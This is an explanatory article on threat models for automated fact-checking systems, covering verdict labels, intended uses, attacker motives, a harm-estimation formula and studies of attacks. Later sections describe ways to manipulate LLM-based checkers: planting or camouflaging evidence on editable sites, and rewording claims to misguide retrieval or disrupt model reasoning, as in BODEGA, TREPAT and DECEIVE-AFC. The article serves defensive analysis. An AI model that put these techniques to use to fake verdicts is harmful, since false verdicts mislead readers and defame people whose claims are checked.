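# Threat models for automated fact-checking systems and the harms of manipulated verdicts

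## How automated fact-checking works and where it is used

An automated fact-checking system is software that takes a factual claim, retrieves relevant documents and judges the claim against them. It returns a verdict, often with a short justification that explains the verdict and names the evidence. Computer scientists have worked on such systems since the early 2010s, mainly because checking by hand is slow. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) that a single claim can take a professional several hours or days.

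Automated fact-checking systems take their evidence from documents that other people write, some of them on sites that anyone can edit, and the claims they check often come from people who want a particular verdict. Outsiders can therefore manipulate the verdict through either the evidence or the claim. The harm depends on how the verdict is used. The same wrong label might hide a post from thousands of readers or only waste a few hours of a journalist's time.

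### From claim to verdict

Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into three stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. Verification consists of predicting a verdict and producing a justification. *FEVER* (2018), by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, introduced the field's best-known dataset and uses the example claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the United States. In a feed of posts about Los Angeles, a claim detector would first have to pick out this sentence. The usual test is check-worthiness, meaning whether the general public would want to know if the statement is true. For example, people would want to know whether a figure for American COVID-19 cases is true, but not whether water is wet. An alternative is to consider only whether readily available evidence could settle the claim. Check-worthiness in particular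 depends heavily on judgement, because social groups disagree about what deserves checking. A claim that the detector misses never gets a verdict, so anyone spreading a false claim benefits when it goes undetected.

The retriever, the component that finds and ranks evidence, then searches a collection of documents. For the claim about the riots, it must find two sentences from two Wikipedia pages. One places the riots in Los Angeles County in April and May 1992, and the other identifies that county as the country's most populous. The words of the claim lead to both pages. Refuting evidence can be harder to find, because a false claim may not mention the detail that would expose it. For example, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" without mentioning Fiji.

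Next, a component called the verifier reads the claim and the evidence and gives a verdict. It should find the claim supported if it has both sentences about Los Angeles, but either sentence alone is not enough evidence for that verdict.

The justification for the riots claim would cite the two sentences and connect them. Guo and colleagues say such a text should be both plausible to a reader and faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the system reached its verdict. A justification can be plausible without being faithful. In tests that Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos report in *AVeriTeC* (2023), ChatGPT correctly judged a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens, but supported its verdict with a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. The texts are also getting longer. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) is part of new work on generating whole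 fact-checking articles that a newsroom could publish.

Once the system has a claim to work on, the remaining stages fit into one line:

f(c, E(c)) = (y, j)

Here c is the claim, E(c) is the evidence that the retriever returns for it, f is the verifier together with whatever writes the explanation, y is the verdict and j is the justification. The formula is useful for analyzing attacks because it separates the parts an outsider can reach from those an outsider usually cannot. Few attackers can alter f, which runs on somebody else's computer, but many can alter c by rewording the claim. Rewording can affect both verification and retrieval, since the verifier takes c as direct input and the retriever builds its search from it. An attacker who edits documents in the collection or adds new ones can also alter E(c) without changing the claim.

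### What the verdicts mean

FEVER's annotators labeled claims as Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information, and much of the research on attacks still uses these labels. A claim is Supported if the selected evidence alone gives a reader strong reason to believe it, and Refuted if the evidence gives stronger reason to believe it is false. Not Enough Information is for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute. Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to be cautious, so a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian". The right label is Not Enough Information, because a person can hold two citizenships.

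Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because systems often do not assess the evidence. Most approaches assume that a source, such as an encyclopedia or a search engine's results, is trustworthy, and treat a claim as true if it agrees with that source. This convention is sensible for research, but it means that a verifier that labels a claim "supported" based on a forged document is working as designed. The fault lies in the designers' assumption that the source could be trusted.

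In a running system, the label Not Enough Information covers much more than the annotators' definition suggests. It is also applied when the retriever misses the evidence, when the verifier misinterprets it, and when a safeguard overrides the verifier. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced 293 claims through a system built on one mid-sized language model. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The retriever found the sentence that refutes this, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as the verdict. Because there was no supporting passage behind that verdict, a validation rule then changed it to Not Enough Information.

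Cases like this were common. When the researchers gave the system small collections in which the evidence was easy to find, it still assigned Not Enough Information to 34 claims that should have been labelled Supported or Refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and validation rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. The sample is small, though ten models from eight families showed the same two kinds of failure on identical evidence. An attacker who only wants a claim to end up unresolved is therefore trying to cause an error that systems already make, and a fair measure of the attack has to subtract the claims that would have been left unresolved without it.

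### From Wikipedia to the open web

The FEVER dataset contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many by negating them, swapping one name for another, or making them more general or specific. Other annotators labelled the results and marked the sentences that justified each label. About 17% of the claims need more than one sentence of evidence.

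The first system for this dataset, a good example of the older design, ranked Wikipedia pages and then sentences by the words they shared with the claim, giving rare words more weight. It passed the highest-ranked sentences to a trained classifier that chose among the three labels. It got 50.9% of verdicts right, where guessing would get about a third, but only 31.9% when answers also had to come with correct evidence. Later systems kept this structure and used better models for each step.

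FEVER can reveal only so much about real disputes because its claims are artificial and its evidence comes from one website. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built AVeriTeC to fix both problems. It has 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Each has a written justification for its verdict and evidence from the web, set out as questions and answers. Annotators searched for evidence published before the claim, so that a system could not just find a later article debunking it. The dataset also adds a fourth label, for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. One example comes from the second public contest on the dataset, which Akhtar, Aly and colleagues describe in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025). An American politician said that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According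 to the answers, emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The claim is labelled as cherry-picking, which does not fit well into a three-label system.

Current systems use a large language model for most of the work. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a sequence in which the model splits a complex claim into smaller ones, a Google search retrieves web pages, and the model reads them and produces a justification and a verdict. Other systems run as agents that decide after each search whether to search again. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) can take up to eight rounds, choosing among web search, two search engines for scholarly papers and a tool that runs code. *The Automatic Verification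 of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on 1,297 claims that combine text and images. In its baseline system, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the questions, answers them from retrieved material, picks the verdict and explains it. Because one model performs all these steps, a passage that misleads it while it is answering a question can also distort the verdict and the explanation.

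With no attacker involved, Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, reached 76.9% accuracy on AVeriTeC's development claims by giving an agent procedures distilled from the guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse. This score is less impressive given the mix of labels. Journalists mostly pick false claims to check, so 61% of the development set is labelled Refuted, and a program that always answered Refuted would score about 61%. Simply prompting GPT-4o with the claim and the evidence gave 62.1%.

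The 2025 contest was stricter. It counted a verdict only if the system had also found adequate evidence, and it limited systems to one modest graphics card and an average of one minute per claim. The winner scored 33.17%, and its developers report in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) that it took 54 seconds per claim. The two contests' results measure different things on different claims, so quoting either without its scoring rule can make the technology look nearly ready or nearly useless.

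Researchers disagree somewhat about where the remaining errors come from. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine models on four datasets and concluded that retrieval is the main limitation, because replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' own raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Pavlíček and colleagues traced most errors to steps after retrieval, but they used small collections where almost any search succeeds. When they ran the same claims against some twenty million Wikipedia passages and full web archives, accuracy dropped by 17 to 29 points. I think these findings are compatible, because evidence is hard to find at realistic scale and systems mishandle some of what they find.

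Usmanova and colleagues found that, on a set of climate claims from social media, classifiers that saw only the claim reached about 62% accuracy and outperformed language models that were given evidence. Adding retrieved evidence made the language models perform worse. So a good score can come from wording patterns in the dataset, and irrelevant documents can worsen verdicts even if nobody planted them.

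None of these scores reflects hostile conditions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) describes the evidence in FEVER, AVeriTeC and similar benchmarks as clean and complete, which is slightly too strong for the 2025 contest. Its organisers searched for altered names, dates and events to add distracting pages to each claim's collection. Those pages are mostly irrelevant, and nobody wrote them to fool a fact-checker. The collections averaged 1,019 web addresses per claim, and the most common sites included the BBC, the New York Times, and also Wikipedia and Reddit, where anyone can post.

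### Who acts on the verdict

The output of an automated fact-checking system can go to other software, professional fact-checkers or the public. In an automatic flagger, other software uses the verdict to label, demote or remove content without prior human review. An assistant to fact-checkers selects claims or finds evidence for a professional, who decides the verdict and can reject the machine's suggestion. An evidence pointer shows sources or an answer to members of the public, who make their own judgement but usually have little time and no training in checking sources.

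The same software can flag disinformation automatically, assist fact-checkers, or assist end users. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022), an early systematic study of attacks on evidence, assumes a model that could be used in any of these ways. The attacks are the same in each case, but their consequences differ.

Researchers often don't specify how their fact-checking systems should be used. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers and recorded who was supposed to use each system, how and for what purpose. A paper could fall into several categories. About 22% aimed to automate fact-checking completely, 18% to assist people who write fact-checks of public claims, 8% to help media consumers and 4% to moderate content automatically. The largest group, 56%, was vague about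 the intended use. Many of these papers proposed to identify misinformation without explaining what would happen to it afterwards, and others presented a dataset or classifier as a contribution to the fight against misinformation without explaining how it would be used. The study's examples of vague papers include the FEVER paper, which Vlachos also co-wrote.

Even for the 22%, the intended use is unclear, because a fully automatic fact-checker could be an evidence pointer that publishes its verdicts for readers or an automatic flagger that feeds them to a platform's moderation software. The methods also fit the stated aims poorly. Among papers whose stated aim was to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included any evidence retrieval.

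Research aims seem to have shifted since the earlier study. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) ran an automated version of its analysis on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024. The share of papers aiming for full automation fell to 7.8%, the share aiming to assist fact-checkers rose to 27.5%, and vague aims became more common. The direction is plausible, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the tool's labels overlapped with human labels by only about 35% on papers that people had already labelled, and the earlier study had picked its papers by citations.

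Vagueness about how a system will be used matters for security because attackers change verdicts to cause some further effect, and that effect depends on the use. Suppose an attack changes the verdict on a false claim from Refuted to Not Enough Information. If an automated flagger acts only on Refuted, the post stays up and the attack has succeeded completely. In a newsroom, the same change may mean an extra hour of searching for a fact-checker. A member of the public gets no clear answer and may go on believing whatever they believed before. An experiment that reports only how many labels changed cannot distinguish these outcomes. If the designers never named a use, nobody can tell which wrong verdicts would be useful to an attacker or whether a person would have caught them.

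Basic research need not have a practical use, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues count openly stated scientific curiosity as a clear aim. They also acknowledge that people use tools in ways their makers did not foresee. The AVeriTeC paper warns against using its data and models to design automated moderation, but a platform could still do so. A statement of intended use is therefore only a starting point, and whoever deploys a system has to assess the threats again for that deployment.

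### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. Without one, a claim that a system is secure or an attack is dangerous has no definite meaning.

A threat model should first state the attacker's goal, including both the verdict sought and its intended effect. The attacker may be able to change the claim, the documents or both. For documents, it matters a great deal whether the attacker can edit existing pages or only add new ones. Abdelnabi and Fritz divide attacks on evidence into camouflaging, which changes relevant evidence so that the system no longer finds or recognises it, and planting, which adds or rewrites evidence to support the attacker's preferred verdict.

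An attacker with black-box access can see only a system's outputs, while one with white-box access can also see its internals. Abdelnabi and Fritz observe that, in practice, access can depend on whether a company releases its model or offers it only through a web page or programming interface. Access can also differ between components. Their own experiments include attackers with full access to the retriever, but never to the verifier. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reports that most attacks on the wording of claims assume black-box access. That assumption may underestimate attackers' access to newer systems. The 2025 contest required models that anyone can download, for good reasons of cost and reproducibility, but this also lets attackers practise on their own copies.

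An attacker's budget covers money, accounts, computing power, the number of documents they can insert and the number of queries they can make before somebody notices. It also includes the models they need to prepare the attack, which Abdelnabi and Fritz list separately as capabilities.

For the riots claim, a social network might run an automatic flagger that uses Wikipedia as its collection and puts a warning on any post whose claim comes out Refuted. A local historian posts the claim, and a rival wants to trigger a false flag, a warning wrongly applied to a true claim. The rival cannot change the historian's words but can edit Wikipedia. Deleting the sentence about the county's population would probably yield only Not Enough Information, which triggers no warning, so the rival has to rewrite the sentence to name a different county as the most populous. The rival has black-box access and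 can post the same claim from a spare account to see whether a warning appears. The rival's resources are one Wikipedia account, a few edits and the time until the false sentence is removed. Crude vandalism is easy to spot, but Abdelnabi and Fritz point to manipulated edits that lasted for years.

The same plan is less likely to work when a newsroom uses the system. The fact-checker sees the verdict next to the altered sentence, may well know that Los Angeles County is the largest, and can open the page's edit history. The rival has to deceive the fact-checker as well as get a wrong verdict from the model, and may do better to choose a fact that fewer people know.

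## What attackers want from a wrong verdict and how it causes harm

People probably attack fact-checkers for the same reasons they spread false stories. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026), in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, list four motives: advertising money from views and clicks, political advantage, damage to a disliked person or company, and the pleasure of fooling people. Abdelnabi and Fritz assume the attacker has a political agenda or hopes for personal gain. Neither list is based on a study of people who attacked an automated fact-checker, so both are educated guesses.

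An attacker with one motive may want several results. A political campaign might want its own false claim labeled Supported, an opponent's true claim labeled Refuted and an old scandal left unresolved. It might also want the checker to be slow on the day before a vote, or to lose the public's trust altogether.

### Who gains and who is hurt

When a checker labels a false claim Supported, the person spreading it gains an endorsement. Yajima and colleagues imagine someone who posts that yesterday's earthquake was artificial, rewords the claim until a checker returns "true", and then publishes the verdict next to the claim as proof. The post attracts more views, which bring in advertising money. Sellers can gain more directly. Abdelnabi and Fritz mention a Wikipedia edit that changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". If a checker relied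 on that page, clinics offering the procedure would profit and their patients would bear the risk.

People do follow wrong answers of this kind. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims written to be hard to check. When ChatGPT's explanation reached the wrong conclusion, participants who read it judged only 35% of those claims correctly, compared with 49% for participants with no help and 54% for those who read Wikipedia passages. Each group had only 16 people and the model is long out of date, but the readers were as much a weakness as the model. They often said the explanation looked convincing or they knew nothing about the topic.

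Marking a true claim Refuted benefits whoever the claim embarrasses, or an enemy who wants the speaker to look like a liar. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on fact-checking agents, gives the example of an attacker targeting a candidate's statements in a presidential debate to sway voters. The candidate loses credibility and may also be wrongly flagged on a platform that flags automatically. The audience loses true information, usually without noticing.

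In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) measured how readers respond to wrong verdicts. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and made some participants read a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each one. ChatGPT wrongly called four of the twenty true headlines false. Belief in those four was 12.75 percentage points lower among participants who had to read the fact-checks than among those who saw none. Nobody had tampered with the verdicts, but readers cannot tell a manipulated verdict from a mistaken one, so a similar effect seems likely when an attacker causes the error. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that error.

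Suppressing a true claim can also backfire on the attacker by drawing attention to it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite research in which removing a message increased its spread on other platforms, and cases where an attempt to hide information made people look for it.

Changing a verdict to Not Enough Information helps anyone who benefits from doubt. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite Wikipedia edits that deleted political scandals and incriminating information. A checker that relied on the edited pages could no longer confirm a true accusation, which would harm the accuser and voters without the politician having to publish anything false. When the claim is false, the person spreading it avoids a refutation, and readers may be worse off than if they had seen no fact-check. In the headline experiment, belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT said it was unsure, and willingness to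 share them rose by 9.77 points. Only two false headlines received an unsure answer, so these figures are weak evidence. Its unsure answers also tended to use phrases like "It is possible that", which may have made the headlines sound more plausible than a bare label would.

An attacker who wants delay or denial of service doesn't need a particular verdict. A false rumour that a polling station has closed only has to go uncorrected until the evening. This goal is realistic because automated checking is slow. At the 2025 AVeriTeC winner's pace of 54 seconds per claim, one machine running without a break could check 1,600 claims a day. Someone who submitted 16,000 junk claims would occupy it for ten days unless the operator filtered them out.

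Propagandists already use this method against people. *Operation Overload*, a report by the Finnish organisation CheckFirst, describes a pro-Russian campaign that flooded more than 800 organisations, many of them newsrooms, with requests to verify fabricated videos and screenshots. According to CheckFirst, the campaign aimed to use up journalists' time or get them to publish debunks that would spread the story further. In the second case, a correct verdict helps the attacker. The campaign also harms people who read other rumours that nobody had time to check.

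Finally, an attacker may want people to stop trusting the checker. That loss of trust helps anyone the checker often contradicts, and it hurts the operator and everyone who would have relied on its correct verdicts. This attacker wants errors that everyone can see, unlike one who wants a false claim endorsed and needs the error to go unnoticed.

It is uncertain how easily trust breaks. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave over 200 people AI advice on various tasks, some of it wrong and accompanied by deliberately misleading explanations. Trust fell gradually when participants repeatedly caught the deception and recovered after a run of honest explanations, which suggests that one embarrassing verdict would not destroy it. Some audiences may lose trust more easily. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, when participants knew which model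 had written the fact-checks, their reactions split along party lines for Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, but not for Perplexity, a rival service.

An attacker who wants to discredit a fact-checking system may not need to cause its errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about circulating claims and recorded 39 major errors in five months. The models accepted many fake images as real, and one dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. OpenAI and Google objected that the test used developer interfaces instead of the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. The count therefore does not measure how often ordinary users see errors, but it shows that anyone looking for embarrassing examples can find them.

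Manipulated verdicts often hurt people who don't use the system. Schlichtkrull and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and found that the intended users overlapped with the people whose statements would be checked in only 8% of the clearly described uses. A developer who consults only users will hear little from people like the local historian whose true post receives a warning.

### From risk factor to harm

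Yajima and colleagues based their taxonomy on three stages from an international guide on safety standards. A risk factor, such as a poisoned web page or a model's tendency to invent facts, can create a hazardous situation, such as a wrong verdict. That situation can lead to harm, for example when a user posts the verdict and spreads a false rumour.

To fill in the stages, they went through 20 known risks of generative AI and considered how each would appear in a fact-checker. They ended up with 32 risks, 17 in normal use and 15 under attack:

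| Stage | Normal use | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | 4: faults in the system or its AI, bad input, external models or data, routine operation | 3: malicious input, poisoned evidence, attacks on the AI model |
| Hazardous situation | 4: wrong verdict, unclear or inaccurate explanation, prohibited output, biased output | The same 4, caused deliberately |
| Harm | 9: defamation, false rumours, posts that draw views for advertising money, disclosure of private information, overconfidence in the system, infringement of rights, breaking the law, encouragement of crime, real-world damage | The same, except overconfidence: 8 |

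Twelve of the 15 attack entries describe the same risk as an entry for normal use, except that someone causes it deliberately, so the number of distinct risks is closer to 20. Because of this overlap, a safeguard that acts late in the sequence, such as human review before a post is removed, can reduce harm from both honest mistakes and attacks, while a filter for poisoned pages helps mainly with attacks.

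Yajima and colleagues also arrange the risks in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. Harms are at the top, hazardous situations in the middle and risk factors at the bottom. An event can occur only if at least one event below it has occurred. If a checker wrongly links a shopkeeper to a crime, for example, an analyst starts with defamation at the top of the tree and asks whether the verdict was wrong, the explanation misleading or the output biased. If the verdict was wrong, the analyst then looks one level down for poisoned evidence, malicious input or a fault in the model. The shopkeeper remains at risk if only one cause is removed, because any of the others can produce the same wrong verdict.

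Yajima and colleagues tried the taxonomy on DEFAME, an open-source system that checks claims in text and images. A language model in DEFAME plans which tools to use, such as web search, reverse image search or a tool that works out where a photograph was taken. It then runs the tools, summarises the results, combines them with the claim, judges the claim and writes a justification, and it can repeat this loop up to three times. They drew a diagram of the data passing between DEFAME, its outside tools and its users, and considered which of the 32 risks could arise at each point. They placed the risk factors in DEFAME itself and in the tools, models and search engines it depends on. The hazardous situations were all inside DEFAME. The harms fell on users, on social media and on third parties affected by users' posts.

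For comparison, they went over the same diagram with STRIDE, a checklist security engineers have long used. The name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. At every point except the users, they found all of these threats but repudiation. STRIDE missed defamation and the spread of false rumours because it lists only threats to an IT system, and those harms happen to people outside that system.

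The comparison is a little unfair to STRIDE, which was not designed to predict social consequences. Yajima and colleagues recommend using both methods, and the gaps in their own list are a good reason to do so. STRIDE includes denial of service, which is not among the 32 risks. Neither includes loss of trust in the checker, although the taxonomy does include too much trust.

The taxonomy is most useful as a checklist, because the evidence behind it is thin. The assessment of DEFAME was qualitative, and nobody attacked the system or observed a rumour spreading from it. Yajima and colleagues expect other systems to have similar risks because their structure is similar. That is plausible for other tools that answer individual users. It is less clear for automatic flaggers, which can hide someone's post without any user passing on the verdict, whereas in the DEFAME diagram third parties are harmed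 after a user posts the result.

The taxonomy also gives no likelihoods. Yajima and colleagues define the size of a risk as its effect multiplied by its likelihood, but leave the measurement to future work because the likelihood depends on how each system is built. Measurement is harder because they classify overconfidence as a harm, even though in their own scenarios it causes harm when users post a wrong verdict because they trust it. As a result, the chance that someone will act on a verdict is not a separate step in the sequence, although it varies greatly between an automatic flagger and a newsroom.

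### Estimating the harm

A simple formula can put that chance back. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published measure:

expected harm = N × p × a × h

N is the number of people or posts the verdict applies to, p is the chance the attack succeeds, a is the chance someone or something acts on the result, and h is the average harm per act. Leaving a false post up counts as an act if a correct verdict would have led to a warning.

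Suppose that residents of a town share a true warning about contaminated tap water in 10,000 posts. A company responsible for the contamination plants evidence to have the claim marked Refuted, and the attack has a 60% chance of success. Each hidden post keeps the warning from two people who would otherwise have seen it. An automatic flagger hides every post whose claim is Refuted, so a is 1:

10,000 × 0.6 × 1 × 2 = 12,000 missed warnings

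Now suppose that a person must approve the verdict before the platform hides anything. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, provide a rough value for a. They gave 208 people without fact-checking expertise eight claims each, with an AI verdict and the documents behind it. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. They used correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7% of the time. With the second figure the calculation becomes:

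10,000 × 0.6 × 0.357 × 2 = 4,284 missed warnings

Review cuts the expected harm by almost two-thirds, although the attack flips the verdict just as often. If one decision covers all 10,000 posts, there is about a 21% chance that 20,000 people miss the warning and a 79% chance that nobody does, so review does not limit the damage when it fails.

The value of a is the least reliable number in this example. A professional fact-checker might approve only 5% of wrong verdicts, which would reduce the total to 600. But the study's participants read genuine documents, and most opened both documents for every claim, whereas a reviewer in the tap water case would be reading the company's forgeries. If the forgeries made the false verdict look as well founded as a correct one, the reviewer might approve it 73.4% of the time, for a total of 8,808. The approval rate also depends on what the screen shows.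 In experiments reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

The attack success rate also cannot serve as a measure of harm, because it can rank a less harmful attack above a more harmful one. On the same numbers, if the company's attack worked 90% of the time against the platform with human review, it would cause an expected 6,426 missed warnings. An attack that worked only 40% of the time against the automatic flagger would cause 8,000.

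If the checker would wrongly refute the warning 10% of the time even without an attack, the attack causes only 10,000 of the 12,000 missed warnings on the platform without review.

How likely a misled reader is to act also depends on the action. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model. When the model argued for the theory, participants believed it more, but the mock social media posts they wrote hardly changed. A manipulated verdict could likewise mislead many readers but prompt few of them to spread the claim. A false medical claim could still cause harm, because a patient can act on it without telling anyone.

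N is not fixed either, because an attacker who gets a favourable verdict will advertise it. In the earthquake scenario, the attacker needs only one "true" verdict among many attempts, so a success rate that looks negligible per attempt can be enough.

Harm per act varies the most. Yajima and colleagues cite the false rumours about a pizza restaurant during the 2016 American election, which ended in a shooting, but most false stories do not end in violence. Attack success rates usually give every test claim equal weight, and the FEVER claims that Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked were mostly not about sensitive subjects. An attack that works on 20 of 1,000 claims has a success rate of only 2%, but if those 20 are about drug doses and polling places, it is more dangerous than an attack that works on 500 claims about films.

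## Attacks through the wording of the claim

The weakest attacker on an automated fact-checking system can choose how to phrase a claim, but cannot edit the documents that the retriever searches or look inside the verifier. In the notation f(c, E(c)) = (y, j), replacing the claim c with a rewording c′ can also change the evidence from E(c) to E(c′), even though the documents stay the same.

A rewording is a valid attack only if it changes the verdict, keeps the meaning and remains understandable to readers. Otherwise an attacker could succeed by replacing a false claim with a true one or by submitting gibberish. *When Claims Evolve* (2025), a study of edited misinformation, checked for meaning and plausibility by asking annotators whether the existing fact-check still helped to verify the new version, whether the new version made the same main claim, and whether a typical social media user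 might write it. It counted an answer as yes only when all three annotators said yes.

### How a rewording can change the verdict

Suppose someone wants a checker to accept the false claim "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899". The tower opened in 1889, and almost any page about it gives that date, so a working system should return Refuted.

The attacker could leave out the name and write about "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars". People who know Paris would recognise it, but the search query may lack the two words most likely to bring up the right page. The attacker could also keep the name and mention in passing that Paris held a world's fair in 1900. The query would still be sensible, but the results may be mostly pages about that fair, which describe the tower as an attraction without giving its opening date. Or the attacker could write "It would be wrong to deny that the Eiffel Tower opened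 in 1899". The retriever may well find the correct date, but the verifier has to interpret two negatives before comparing the claim with that date, and one mistake in doing so changes the verdict from Refuted to Supported.

All these versions state the same falsehood, but "The Eiffel Tower opened in the late nineteenth century" is true, so a checker that answers Supported is right. An experimenter who counts that answer as a successful attack has made a mistake. Published experiments contain many mistakes of this kind.

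A current system would probably get this famous tower right however the attacker worded the claim. For less familiar subjects, disrupting the search can be effective because retrieval is already weak. Usmanova and colleagues found that on AVeriTeC, traditional word matching put 12.6% of the annotated evidence among its top five results, while the two leading systems from the 2025 contest managed less than 8%. When retrieval depends this much on matching words, the wording of the claim affects which evidence the system finds.

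### Early attacks and the BODEGA benchmark

Researchers began attacking FEVER systems soon after the dataset appeared. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) used simple rules to alter claims according to patterns common in the training data, and some systems lost up to 29 percentage points of accuracy. A second FEVER contest then invited teams to break fact-checking systems as well as build them. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) reports that the three valid entries relied mainly on people writing new claims with known difficulties, such as dates to compare, sums to work out or ambiguous names, rather than rewording existing claims.

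Other attacks targeted retrieval. Liu and colleagues report that rewriting claims in a chatty style cut one retriever's recall, the share of relevant pages it found, from 90% to 72.2%. Another attack replaced specific names with general words, such as "Harvard University" with "university". This also hurt retrieval, but it changed the meaning of the claim, which was no longer about Harvard. As early as 2019, *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* noted that evaluations often ignored this problem and proposed scores that account for whether the attacking claims are themselves correct.

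Przybyła and colleagues built a benchmark, BODEGA, that simulates someone trying to get text past a platform's filter. Its four tasks are recognising hyperpartisan news articles, spotting propaganda in single sentences, checking FEVER claims and detecting rumours in Twitter threads. Each task has about 400 texts to attack, and each attempt gets a score:

score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

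Confusion is 1 if the classifier changes its decision and 0 if it does not. A trained model estimates semantic similarity, and character similarity depends on how many single-character edits separate the two texts. Both similarities range from 0 to 1. The score is the product of all three values, so a rewording that changes the decision, with a semantic similarity of 0.8 and a character similarity of 0.95, scores 0.76. A rewording that does not change the decision scores 0, no matter how similar it is to the original.

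In one of their examples, a classifier labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as containing propaganda, with 94.76% certainty. An attack program tried 26 variants and found that replacing "Despite" with "Given" changed the label to non-propaganda, with 54.65% certainty. Przybyła and colleagues consider this a good example because the meaning changes so little. That is debatable, since "despite" introduces an obstacle and "given" a reason. The character term can also be too strict, because it penalises a thorough rewrite that keeps the meaning.

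Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Attacks on Google's language model Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT, a much smaller model from 2018.

BODEGA also counts how often the attacker queries the classifier, because a platform might block an account that submits thousands of near-identical posts. Some early methods needed several thousand queries for one success. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) therefore caps attackers at 50 queries per text, which is within the estimated 10 to 100 posts a day that social networks allow. Its method, TREPAT, uses a language model to rephrase a text. Against BERT on the fact-checking task, the simple version of TREPAT, which submits the rephrasings as they are, changed 64% of decisions with an average of 25 queries per text, or about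 39 per success. An older method that replaces single words changed 31% with an average of 47 queries per text, or about 151 per success.

These figures do not apply to a working fact-checker. In BODEGA's fact-checking task, the claim and its evidence form a single text, there is no document search, and TREPAT can reword the evidence as well as the claim. The attack program also receives the classifier's confidence scores, whereas someone posting on a real platform usually learns only whether the post got through.

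### DECEIVE-AFC

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacks complete systems that search the live web. The attacker has black-box access and no control over sources. A successful attack must produce a wrong verdict without changing the claim's meaning. The system's justification must also stay relevant to the claim, because an off-topic explanation would alert readers.

They group their rewordings into three families:

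- **Search engine misguidance** makes the important words harder to search for, through rare synonyms, indirect names, irrelevant background or keywords scattered over several clauses.
- **LLM reasoning disruption** makes the claim harder to interpret, through nested clauses, conditional phrasing, double negatives or true but unrelated statements.
- **Structural complexity escalation** turns a single fact into a chain of facts. If the claim identifies a person only through a relative, the system has to work out who the person is before it can check anything, and an error there ruins every later step.

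An attacker who tests many rewordings of a claim on the target system might hit usage limits or attract attention. Ou and colleagues therefore tested rewordings on a surrogate, a stand-in system that the attacker can query freely. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search. One language model reworded the claim, the surrogate fact-checked it, and another model compared the new verdict and justification with the old ones. A separate component checked whether the meaning had changed. A planner then decided whether to stop, refine the wording or switch strategy. Each claim went through at most ten rounds.

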